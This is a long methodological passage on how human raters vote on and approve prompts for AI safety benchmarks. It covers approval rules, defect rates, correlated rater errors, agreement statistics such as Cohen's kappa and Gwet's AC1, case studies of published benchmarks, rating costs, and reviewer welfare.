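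A qualification test checks whether raters can apply the criteria. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of student questions designed to elicit bad teaching from an AI tutor, such as handing over a full solution. Its raters studied worked examples, including a borderline one for each category, then labelled a pilot batch and discussed their disagreements. They also had to get at least eight out of ten right on a test, which 24 of 33 crowd workers did. Ten yes-or-no questions will stop most guessers, who would pass about 5% of the time, but they are much worse at separating good raters from mediocre ones. Someone who is right 70% of the time would still pass 38% of the time, compared with 82% for someone who is right 85% of the time.

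Gold items continue to test raters while they work. Quaye and colleagues made them 10% of what each rater saw, or roughly 50 to 60 items per rater if the 14 raters shared the work equally. That is enough to estimate a rater's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. Average accuracy was 92% on the safety of images but 82% on the safety of prompts. One rater scored below 75% on prompts. The team read that rater's answers, saw that many were "unsure", and concluded that the rater was probably working carefully, so it kept the ratings.

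Gold items need to include plenty of defective prompts, or a rater who approves everything will score well. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about online shopping, excluded workers who overwhelmingly chose one side of the scale regardless of the item. That test is less useful for prompts, because a careful rater will also approve almost everything when defects are rare.

Raters should vote without seeing each other's answers. In simulations, *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) found that majority voting was sensitive to raters copying the previous vote, and the paper recommends hiding earlier votes. Differences in accuracy between raters made little difference to the results, provided the average accuracy stayed the same. Any discussion can wait until everyone has voted.

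The team must also decide whether to discard rejected prompts, as Zhu and colleagues did, or repair them. For *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), native Bengali speakers read 570 synthetic prompts line by line, and prompts that failed were revised or dropped. For *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), three experts reviewed all 155 attacks on AI agents and voted to accept, revise or exclude each one. All three agreed on 93 attacks, and two agreed on the rest. Revised prompts need a new vote, preferably from people who did not suggest the change. If a category loses many prompts, the team has to generate replacements to preserve the benchmark's balance.

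### What voting achieves

Suppose each of *n* raters judges a prompt correctly with probability *p*, whether the prompt is good or defective, and their mistakes are independent. If a prompt needs at least *m* approvals, the chance that a good prompt passes is

*G* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *m* to *n*

The chance *B* that a defective prompt passes comes from the same formula with *p* and 1 − *p* swapped, because a rater approves a defective prompt only by mistake. If a share *e* of the candidates is defective, the defect rate after the vote is

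*e*′ = *eB* / ((1 − *e*)*G* + *eB*)

If three raters judge independently and are each right 85% of the time, all three are right about 61.4% of the time and exactly two are right 32.5% of the time, so the majority is right 93.9% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are defective, majority approval keeps about 845 good prompts and 6 defective ones. Requiring all three to approve reduces the defective prompts to an average of about 0.3, but keeps only about 553 good ones.

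| Approval rule (each rater 85% accurate, 10% of candidates defective) | Defect rate after the vote | Good prompts discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater | 1.9% | 15% |
| Both of two | 0.3% | 28% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 6% |
| All of three | 0.06% | 39% |
| Three of five | 0.3% | 3% |
| Four of five | 0.03% | 16% |
| All of five | 0.002% | 56% |

Requiring approval from both of two raters lets through about as many defective prompts as requiring a majority of five, but it rejects roughly ten times as many good ones. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used a two-person rule of this kind to screen harmful questions for quality and repetition. The four-of-five rule from FVH-Bench lets through few defective prompts and rejects few good ones. On these assumptions, a set of 669 approved prompts would probably contain no defective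 ones.

In the earlier example of a model with a true compliance rate of 1%, a defect rate of 0.7% would add about 0.7 percentage points to the score, while a defect rate of 0.06% would add less than 0.1. A team can make up for the discarded prompts by generating more candidates. For 1,000 final prompts, it would need about 1,170 candidates if a majority of raters must approve each prompt, and about 1,810 if all of them must.

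Real raters are unlikely to be equally good at recognising good and defective prompts. Suppose they approve 95% of the good prompts but notice only 70% of the defective ones, perhaps because they skim. Their overall accuracy on this mix of candidates is 92.5%, higher than the earlier 85%, but a majority of three leaves a defect rate of 2.4%, more than three times the earlier rate. Teams should therefore calculate accuracy separately for good and defective gold items.

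### Whether raters make mistakes independently

A small study of synthetic harmful comments directly tests the model. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, had language models play invented Reddit users and write trolling comments. Five people judged 100 comments, half from models told to troll and half from models told to be helpful. The average rater matched the intended label 88.8% of the time, and the majority vote 96% of the time.

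If five such raters made mistakes independently, their majority should be right 98.8% of the time, or wrong about once in 100. Instead it was wrong four times, about as often as a majority of three independent raters, which would be right 96.5% of the time. If the five raters' mistakes were independent, four or more majority errors would occur about 3% of the time, so this result is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the raters shared some errors.

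Some of the four mistakes may have been correct judgments, because answers were scored against what the model had been told to write. If a model was told to troll but wrote a harmless comment, raters who called it harmless would be counted as wrong, even though they had found the kind of defect that approval is meant to catch.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test. The benchmark contains about 51,000 safe and unsafe queries and responses in 13 language settings, based on AI regulations and policies from different jurisdictions. Ten people judged each of 260 sampled responses, and individually they matched the benchmark's label 72.6% of the time. If raters with that accuracy judged independently, the majority would match the label for 89% of the responses. The actual majority matched it for 82.7%, or about 17 fewer responses. Both percentages count a tie as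 a failure. Here, too, some of the labels may be wrong, because language models assigned them and the responses were deliberately borderline.

Both results fall short of the prediction, which can happen even if raters never see each other's answers. The formula gives every prompt the same chance of being judged correctly, but real prompts vary in difficulty, and raters tend to get the same hard ones wrong.

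### Shared blind spots

Correlated mistakes reduce the value of each extra vote. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining many solvers, gives the number of independent voters that a correlated group is worth:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.1, five raters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent raters, and a thousand are equivalent to only about ten. A correlation of roughly 0.17 would make five raters equivalent to three, as in the results of Lee and colleagues. This is a rough guide, because the formula describes how much the share of votes varies, not how often the majority is right.

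Adding more raters does not help catch defects that most people miss. *Odds Law* proves that, as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, suppose raters notice 92% of ordinary defects but only 22% of a hidden kind that makes up a tenth of the total, for an average of 85%.

| Raters, majority rule | Defects missed if all are equally easy to notice | Defects missed if a tenth are hidden |
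| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 9.7% |

Going from three raters to nine eliminates almost all the ordinary defects but leaves nearly all the hidden ones. Requiring unanimous approval works better, because any one rater who notices a defect can block the prompt. With three raters, this rule would miss 4.8% of all defects in this example, which is still about 14 times the 0.3% it would miss if all defects were equally easy to notice. It also cannot catch a defect that no rater recognises.

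Raters may share a blind spot because they come from similar backgrounds or because the instructions misled them all in the same way. Lee and colleagues recruited their five raters from university community boards, and all were between 25 and 34. Some contestants in Adversarial Nibbler exploited phrases with a hidden meaning in a particular culture, such as "flipping the bird", American slang for a rude gesture. Raters who do not know such a phrase may reject a harmful prompt because they think it is harmless. Shared blind spots can therefore lead a group to reject good prompts as well as approve defective ones.

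Choosing raters with different knowledge helps more than adding raters of the same kind. Hazra and colleagues had undergraduates check whether the science in each question was sound, and doctoral students with teaching experience check whether the question posed the intended risk. Crowd workers then judged the risk using plain-language definitions. For BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues hired people whose first or primary language matched that of the text.

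Language models can share blind spots too. *JABER* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine labels, points out that LLM judges with a common model family, training data or instructions tend to make similar errors, so their agreement may reflect a shared bias. BabelSafe removed items based on a vote by five language models, at least four of which had to agree on a label. The models came from five companies, which should help, but the four-of-five row in the earlier table probably still overstates how reliable their vote was.

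### Why a strict rule can make a benchmark easier

Approval rules discard subtle good prompts more often than obvious ones. A request that hides its purpose behind professional language is more likely to lose a vote or two than an openly harmful one, which everyone approves. Stricter rules therefore discard more of the subtle prompts.

Suppose all the candidate prompts are good. Half are plain, and each rater approves 95% of them. The other half are subtle, and each rater approves 75% of them. A model complies with 2% of the plain prompts and 10% of the subtle ones, so its true compliance rate on the full set is 6%.

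| Rule | Subtle prompts in the final set | Compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 50% | 6.0% |
| Two of three | 46% | 5.7% |
| All of three | 33% | 4.6% |

Requiring unanimous approval lowers the model's measured compliance by nearly a quarter, even though the model has not changed and no prompt in the full set was defective. Checking the final benchmark would not reveal this, because every remaining prompt is sound.

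BabelSafe shows that raters matched the label less often as the material became subtler. Individual raters matched it for 88.1% of the simple "seed" queries, 82.8% of the "refined" queries, which the pipeline had rewritten in professional or bureaucratic language, and 72.6% of the borderline responses. If three such raters all had to match the label, and their mistakes were independent, about 68% of the seed queries, 57% of the refined queries and 38% of the responses would pass.

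The material people disagreed about was also harder for the safety filter that Zhao and colleagues trained. The larger version of the filter had an F1 score of 0.97 on seed queries, 0.90 on refined queries and 0.66 on responses. F1 reflects both missed harms and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The drop on responses may be partly because the training data contained no BabelSafe responses.

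Older research on language classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that classifiers of offensive language did much worse on test items that annotators disagreed about, and warned that leaving such items out of a test could make systems look better than they are. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that annotators agreed less on the examples that remained after test sets were filtered to keep those that were hard for models, and that filtering with stronger models lowered agreement further.

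Requiring majority approval could change the balance of a benchmark, as the votes in Adversarial Nibbler show. Contestants labelled 821 images as sexually explicit and 407 as showing stereotypes or bias. At least three of the five raters applied the first label to 769 images but the second to only 3. Just 150 images received even one rater's vote for the stereotype category. A majority rule would have kept most of the sexual category but almost eliminated the stereotype category, which contestants had assigned to more than a quarter of the entries. Quaye and colleagues suggest that personal background strongly affects what people see as a stereotype. Some contestants may also have mislabelled their entries, but the votes alone cannot show how many did.

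The effect is not universal. *PADMÉ* (2026) used LLM judges to filter pairs of examples for a dataset that tests automated evaluators of AI agents. The filtering raised agreement on the labels, but people were not significantly more likely to feel sure about the pairs it kept. However, the judges were models rather than people, and the comparison used only 150 pairs.

Human votes also reflect only the difficulty that people can perceive. Zhao and colleagues took their refined harmful queries and added text optimised to slip past a filter. Human agreement stayed at 82.8%, but the smaller version of their filter, when trained on BabelSafe alone, caught only 52% of the queries with the added text, compared with 89% of those without it. A human approval rule would therefore not have removed the harder versions.

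Teams can limit the loss by having an expert review prompts with split votes and restore those that meet the specification. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) discusses another option, keeping ambiguous items and recording how the votes were distributed. This suits prompts whose harmfulness is contested, but not prompts that some raters misread. It also takes many more votes per item.

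### How published benchmarks used their votes

A benchmark paper may report several ratings per item even if people voted on only some of the items. The votes may also have been used only to measure quality, without removing defective items. For the main examples, the table shows whether every item was voted on and whether the votes were used to remove defective ones.

| Benchmark | People per rated item | Items rated by people | What the votes did |
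| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FVH-Bench | 5 | Every candidate that passed the automatic review | Removed prompts with fewer than four approvals |
| WildGuardTest | 3 | All 1,725 prompt-response pairs | Set the labels and removed undecided items |
| Adversarial Nibbler | 5 | All 1,518 submitted pairs | Scored and labelled entries, without removing any |
| SafeTutors | 2, 1 and 3 in successive stages | A part of the 5,955 items | Removed a few items and flagged others |
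| BabelSafe | 10 | A random sample of 1,040 from about 51,000 | Measured quality only |
| Persona-based comments | 5 | A sample of 100 | Measured quality only |

WildGuardTest comes close to full multi-rater approval, but its raters voted on each item's label rather than on whether to keep it. The benchmark needs both harmful and harmless prompts, so a supposedly harmful prompt that the majority found harmless could stay in with a new label. Only items without two matching votes had to be removed, which could happen because raters were allowed to answer "unsure". Rao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the whole set and inspected every item on which it disagreed with the human label. This could catch errors that the raters shared, unless GPT-4 made them too. For their much larger training set of 86,759 items, they relied mainly on automatic labels and audited a sample of 500 by human vote.

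In Adversarial Nibbler, where people wrote the prompts, the raters' votes determined the contestants' scores. An entry earned 0.2 points for each of the five raters who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe. A disputed entry earned fewer points but stayed in the dataset, so later users can still see the raters' disagreement over stereotypes.

Human raters voted on 20 items of each of four types in each BabelSafe language setting, about 2% of the benchmark, to measure agreement with its labels. Lee and colleagues also used votes only to measure quality. Half of their 100 comments were harmless controls made for the test, so the votes covered about 50 comments of the harmful kind, compared with the 3,000 that each of their models generated.

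It is harder to tell how much of SafeTutors was checked. Hazra and colleagues write that two undergraduates per subject verified "every instance", but they list only 1,500 of the 5,955 items in each of the first two stages and 3,600 in the crowd stage. Even those figures may be too high. Six undergraduates with 250 items each would produce 1,500 labels, enough to label only 750 items twice. Similarly, 24 crowd workers with 150 items each could give three votes to 1,200 items, not 3,600.

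The votes led to some corrections. The first two stages conflicted on 57 items, and a senior researcher removed 21 of them and kept 36 with a flag. But the doctoral students confirmed the intended risk category for only 87.1% of the items they rated. If the items they did not rate were similar, about one in eight of those would also be in the wrong category or otherwise unsuitable.

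## What agreement between raters shows

Benchmark papers often summarise their raters' votes with an agreement statistic. It measures only how consistently the raters voted, so a high value does not prove that the prompts are good. The choice of statistic also matters a great deal when raters approve nearly every prompt, because the same votes can score below zero on one statistic and close to the maximum of 1 on another.

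### The statistics in common use

Percentage agreement is the share of prompts on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even if neither rater reads the prompts. If each approves a random 90% of the prompts, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance, then

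κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Cohen calculated *C* from each rater's own approval rate. If the two rates are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then *C* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels, provided every prompt gets the same number of votes. *A* is the share of rater pairs that agree on a prompt, averaged over all prompts. A four-to-one split among five raters counts as 60%, because six of the ten pairs agree. Chance agreement is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the share of all votes that are approvals.

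Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers use it when some votes are missing, or when raters give scores and a gap between 1 and 5 should count for more than a gap between 4 and 5. For two raters and simple categories, alpha is closer to Scott's pi, an older statistic that uses the raters' average approval rate, than to Cohen's kappa, as the formulas in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, show. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, equates alpha with kappa in this case. Pi and kappa differ little unless one rater approves far more than the other.

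Gwet's own statistic, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

AC1 = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), with *C* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Gwet reasoned that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that guesses match half the time. Nobody can see which votes were guesses, so Gwet estimated their share as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of votes that are approvals. This estimate is 100% when half the votes are approvals and falls towards zero as the votes become one-sided. The chance term is half this estimate.

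When verdicts are evenly balanced, the choice of statistic makes little difference. In Gwet's worked example, two raters agree on 75 of 100 cases, and each divides the cases roughly evenly between the two categories. Cohen's kappa is 0.51, and Scott's pi and AC1 are both 0.50.

### When nearly every prompt passes

Automatic filters have usually removed the worst prompts before people review a benchmark, so the votes are rarely balanced. Suppose two raters see 100 prompts and vote as follows.

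| | Rater B approves | Rater B rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A approves | 94 | 3 |
| Rater A rejects | 3 | 0 |

The raters agree on 94% of the prompts, and each approves 97%. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, slightly more than the observed agreement, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = −0.03. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also about −0.03. For Gwet's AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.94.

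Kappa is so low because the raters never rejected the same prompt. In the next table, each rater still rejects three prompts, and only the number of shared rejections changes.

| Prompts that both reject | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kappa depends almost entirely on a handful of rejections, while AC1 stays close to the percentage agreement.

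Statisticians disagree about which behaviour is better. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, favour AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*. In one of their comparisons, two clinicians agreed on nine of ten patients about a personality disorder that one of them diagnosed in nobody. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Kappa is always 0 when one rater gives every case the same answer and the other does not, however often they agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, reports kappas of exactly 0 for this reason. Kappa can also fall below zero when agreement is fairly high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), raters of legal summaries gave identical scores 78.6% of the time on one question, and kappa was −0.11.

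*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) points out that 2*q*(1 − *q*) is really the chance that two independent raters with the same approval rate would *disagree*. At a fixed level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the votes become more one-sided, even though such votes make agreement easier to reach. In the paper's example, two raters each approve 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

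The 100 prompts are another example. The two raters each rejected three prompts and disagreed on six, the most possible, yet their AC1 was 0.94. Two people who each rejected three prompts at random would get the same score on average.

For prompt approval, this is a serious objection to relying on AC1 alone. The team needs to know whether its raters can recognise a defective prompt, and these two never agreed on one. Perhaps each rejected three good prompts by mistake, or all six prompts are defective and each rater caught a different three. No agreement statistic can distinguish these cases, so somebody has to read the six prompts.

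Verbal labels add to the confusion. Many papers use a scale by Landis and Koch that runs from "poor" at or below 0 to "almost perfect" above 0.80. Its creators admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. On this scale, the agreement on the 100 prompts is "poor" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, because Landis and Koch devised it for kappa. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, applies it to PABAK, another substitute for kappa. For approve-or-reject votes, PABAK is 2*A* − 1, which would give the 100 prompts 0.88, also "almost perfect".

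Similar kappas can come from very different votes. WildGuardTest, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, had a kappa of 0.55 on prompt harmfulness, and MEMBRANE had 0.56 although its majority verdicts were all the same.

### What a paper should report

A paper can avoid most of these problems by publishing the vote counts. For two raters, four numbers are enough: how many prompts both approved, how many both rejected, and how many each rejected alone. For a larger panel, the paper can list how many prompts drew no objections, one objection, two and so on. These should be the original independent votes, since discussion raises agreement. *RupeeBias* uses the original independent votes for its agreement figures.

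Reports should name any coefficient they use and give the percentage agreement and a confidence interval with it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* gives percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, so readers can at least see that the ratings are one-sided. Intervals can be very wide in small samples. For one diagnosis in 19 patients, Wongpakaran and colleagues report a kappa of 0.44 with a standard error of 0.33, so a rough 95% interval runs from −0.2 to the maximum of 1.

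Planted defects make the figures more informative. Suppose the same two raters also see 50 prompts with known defects. Both reject 40, each alone rejects another 4, and both miss 2. Over all 150 prompts, kappa is 0.78, although the raters and their verdicts on the original 100 have not changed. The higher figure reflects their ability to recognise defects like the planted ones, which they had little chance to show on the original 100. A paper that includes planted defects should say so and report the two groups separately, because readers might otherwise think 0.78 describes the benchmark.

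### The figures for OpenSafeIntent

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports AC1 for a benchmark whose raters approved almost everything. The benchmark tests whether models adjust their help to the user's intent. It has 115 prompt sets, each with a benign, a malicious and an ambiguous "dual-use" version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for 805 prompts in all. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Four computer science undergraduates, two of them apparently co-authors, then reviewed the sets independently after the team explained the task to them in person.

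| Question about each set | Mean share of yes answers | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the harm category correct? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Is the type of task correct? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Do the prompts sound human? | 92.8% | 0.85 |
| Do all three versions share a topic? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Is the benign prompt benign? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Could the dual-use prompt be benign or malicious? | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Is the malicious prompt malicious? | 100% | 1.00 |

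These figures let us reconstruct much of the voting. If all four students answered for all 115 sets, each question drew 460 answers, and a yes rate of 97.8% means that ten of the answers about the dual-use prompt were "no". Those ten must have fallen on ten different sets, because AC1 would not otherwise round to 0.95. Fleiss' kappa would then be about −0.02.

Students answered "no" 33 times when asked whether the prompts sound human, and those answers were spread over 27 to 30 sets, or about a quarter of the benchmark. Pairs of students gave matching answers 87% of the time, almost exactly what would be expected if they had answered "no" at random at the same rate, so Fleiss' kappa would be between 0.01 and 0.05. The students may have had different ideas of what an artificial prompt sounds like, or one of them may have been much stricter than the others, but an AC1 of 0.85 doesn't show either.

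Raters raised no objections in their 2,300 answers to the other five questions. Kappa is undefined for these answers because observed and chance agreement are both 1. The automatic checks may explain the lack of objections, since they had already discarded sets with the wrong intent or mismatched tasks. But raters who accepted whatever was in the spreadsheet would have produced the same result.

Uppaal and colleagues removed a set only if all four students called its overall quality poor, so one favourable vote was enough to keep it. If each student independently recognises a poor set 85% of the time, all four recognise it 52% of the time, and 48% of poor sets stay in. If each student recognises a poor set only 70% of the time, 76% stay in.

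Such a lenient rule almost never discards a good set, and it keeps the subtle prompts that stricter rules tend to remove, but it is a weak filter. The ten sets with a disputed dual-use prompt all appear to have stayed in, so flagging them would help users score models with and without them. The students were also not asked to compare the paraphrases with the original prompts, although paraphrases make up 460 of the 805 prompts.

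### Why raters disagree

The ten lone objections could be mistakes or the most useful votes in the review. A team can tell which only by finding out why its raters disagreed.

Rating speed often reveals careless raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The median rating took two minutes, and the team checked how often each person took less than half, a third or a quarter of that time. They removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as suspiciously fast ratings or giving every conversation the same label. Gold items can catch careless raters who work at a normal pace.

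Unclear criteria produce disagreements that cluster around particular rules. If the instructions for a fraud category do not mention practical jokes, one careful rater may approve every prompt about prank calls while another rejects them all. The team can test whether a rule is unclear by rewriting it and having new raters vote. If the disagreements mostly disappear, the original wording was probably at fault.

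Other prompts are ambiguous however clear the rules are. "How do I get into my neighbour's flat?" could come from a burglar or from somebody who has promised to feed the cat. It helps to ask raters what they think the user wants before asking whether the request is harmful. If their answers to the first question differ, the wording is causing disagreement. Ambiguity is a defect in a prompt that is supposed to be plainly malicious, but the dual-use prompts in OpenSafeIntent have to be ambiguous. If one student sees only an innocent purpose in such a prompt and another sees only a criminal one, their disagreement may show that the prompt works.

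Finally, people who understand a request the same way and read the same instructions can still disagree about whether it is harmful. Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to study these differences. They recruited raters from different age and ethnic groups and asked them 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and related matters. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. After the removals, each conversation had 104 ratings. Just over 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

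Agreement within groups also differed, but the ranking of groups depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, while White raters agreed most by two others, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues caution that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences from rater error, poor task design or low-quality items. DICES raters read whole conversations and mainly rated the chatbot's last reply, so people might disagree less about a single prompt.

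### Majority labels or recorded disagreement

Most benchmarks treat the majority verdict as the truth for practical reasons. Each prompt has to be either included or excluded, and developers need to know in advance which answers will count against their model. Combining verdicts also removes many individual raters' mistakes. If the benchmark follows a written policy, a rater's dislike of that policy is not a reason to change a label.

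Aroyo and colleagues argue that a single truth hides real differences between groups of people and can do harm when developers rely on it. James advises researchers to report how votes were spread and to consider preserving disagreement when a task is subjective. A majority verdict can also depend on who happened to be on the panel. If 40% of the population would call a prompt harmful, a random panel of five would reach a majority for "harmful" 32% of the time, so a second panel could easily reverse the first. A random panel of 104 raters, the number in DICES, would reach that majority less than 2% of the time.

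Even a large panel's majority can differ from expert judgement. In DICES, the crowd's majority disagreed with trust-and-safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts called 30% unsafe that the crowd called safe, so a benchmark that relied on the crowd would have classed those roughly 105 conversations as safe. The reverse happened for only 4%. The experts wrote the rating guidelines, so their labels are a good guide to the policy, but not necessarily a better guide than the crowd's to what the public finds harmful.

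Recorded votes are most useful where raters understand a request in the same way but disagree about how harmful it is. Suppose every rater judges 900 prompts harmful, and only three in five raters judge another 100 harmful. A model that complies with 9 of the 900 and 40 of the 100 has an overall compliance rate of 4.9%. A developer would learn far more from separate rates of 1% for the unanimous prompts and 40% for the disputed ones.

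### Agreement and correctness

James distinguishes reliability (people apply a rule consistently) from validity (the result measures what it should). Badly written instructions can produce high agreement on the wrong answer, so James recommends also reporting evidence of validity, such as a comparison with an external reference.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reverse can also happen, where individual raters agree poorly but their average is still informative. The benchmark tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, for instance by leaving major life choices to the user. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, scores each response by deducting points from ten. For comparison, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 responses, with about five people per response.

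| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- |
| Each crowdworker with the mean of the others | 0.32 |
| o3 with the mean of the crowdworkers | 0.58 |
| Pairs of LLM judges | 0.72 to 0.80 |

The crowdworkers agreed less with one another than o3 did with their mean score. When Sturgeon and colleagues read cases where o3 and the crowd disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked subject knowledge or spent too little time on each response. If so, more agreement among the crowdworkers would not necessarily have made their scores more accurate.

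The comparison slightly favours o3, because the mean rating from all the crowdworkers is less noisy than the mean that leaves one out. The authors also wrote the scoring rules that o3 followed, so they may have preferred its verdicts partly because it applied those rules the way they would. LLM judges agreed with each other even more, which could reflect shared training as well as accuracy.

The crowdworkers rated responses, not prompts, so the low alpha is not evidence that people would disagree as much about which prompts belong in a benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote and scored the test prompts, and the authors manually inspected samples. Deciding whether a prompt asks for a forged document is a narrower task than scoring an assistant's support for human agency on a ten-point scale, and raters could well agree more on it.

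## Costs, rating budgets and combined designs

Having raters vote on every prompt takes many times more work than estimating the defect rate from a sample. A team can reduce that work by asking for extra votes only when raters disagree, or by having an LLM judge check every prompt first.

### A worked example with 6,000 prompts

Suppose a team has generated 6,000 prompts, of which 300 (5%) are defective. It can hire raters who are right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently. Each vote takes one minute and costs $0.40 in pay and fees. The team can also use experts, who are assumed to be always right and who take three minutes and cost $3 per review. These figures are all assumptions, and a team should substitute its own.

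The sample needs experts because ordinary raters greatly overestimate a low defect rate. In a sample of 300 prompts, one rater would reject about 13 of the 15 defective prompts but also about 43 of the 285 good ones. The apparent defect rate would be 18.5%. If gold items have shown how accurate the rater is, the team can correct this figure with the Rogan-Gladen formula, a method from 1978 that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply to LLM judges:

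*e* = (*r* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *r* is the share of prompts the rater rejects, *q*₀ is the share of good prompts the rater approves, and *q*₁ is the share of defective prompts the rater rejects. In the example, (0.185 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) gives the true defect rate of 5%.

| Method | Judgments | Hours | Cost | Defective prompts left | Good prompts lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
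| Experts read a random sample of 300 | 300 | 15 | $900 | 285 | 0 |
| Three votes on every prompt | 18,000 | 300 | $7,200 | 18 | 346 |
| Two votes, plus a third if they disagree | 13,530 | 226 | $5,410 | 18 | 346 |

If the experts find 15 defective prompts in the sample, they can remove only those 15, although the 95% interval for the defect rate in the whole set runs from 2.8% to 8.1%, or roughly 170 to 490 prompts.

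Asking for a third vote only when two raters disagree gives the same result as collecting three votes on every prompt, because two matching votes are already a majority of three. Independent raters with 85% accuracy disagree on 25.5% of prompts (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), so the team needs 1,530 third votes instead of 6,000, which saves about a quarter of all votes. The third rater should not know that the first two disagreed, because that could affect their vote.

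The same idea reduces the number of votes larger panels need. If voting on a prompt stops once either side has three votes, the outcome always matches a majority of five, but the average prompt needs only 3.5 votes. The total falls from 30,000 votes to about 20,900, only 16% more than with three votes on every prompt. This procedure accepts about 8 defective prompts and rejects about 150 good ones.

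### When each method is the better choice

Sample checks are best for benchmarks that change often. A team that replaces its prompts every month to guard against leaks would spend $10,800 a year on samples, or about $65,000 on approval with third votes only where needed. Three experts can read a sample of 300 prompts in a day, while ten raters working four hours a day would need nearly six days to vote on the full set, once recruited and trained. Sampling also makes better use of scarce specialists, who may be the only people able to tell whether a request about chemistry or medicine makes sense.

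A sample can also show that approval would do more harm than good. If only 30 of the 6,000 prompts were defective, a majority of three raters would remove 28 of them and about 360 good prompts, or roughly 13 for each defective one.

Approval is easier to justify when a benchmark will stay in use for a long time, because a sample check can reveal a problem without fixing it. The earlier model complies with 1% of valid prompts and 95% of harmless ones. If all the defective prompts are harmless and any answer counts as a failure, its measured failure rate is about 5.5% after the sample check and 1.3% after majority approval. Approval costs about 90 cents per prompt, but the team pays this once for a benchmark that many others may use. Approval also gives users a record of which prompts were disputed.

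The independence of a check depends more on whom the team hires than on the method. Approval panels often come from outside because authors rarely have 226 hours to spare, but a team could also hire outsiders to check its sample, which would cost less.

### Reviewers' exposure to disturbing material

With three votes on every prompt, raters read valid harmful prompts about 17,100 times. Using a third vote only when the first two disagree reduces this to about 12,900. Experts who check a sample of 300 read 285 such prompts. If 20 raters shared the 18,000 votes equally, each would spend 15 hours, mostly reading requests for help with harmful acts.

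In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) made participation voluntary for annotators of their jailbreak-response benchmark and told them beforehand how their labels would be used. For wider use, they recommend briefing reviewers, letting them opt out and providing a way to escalate especially severe cases.

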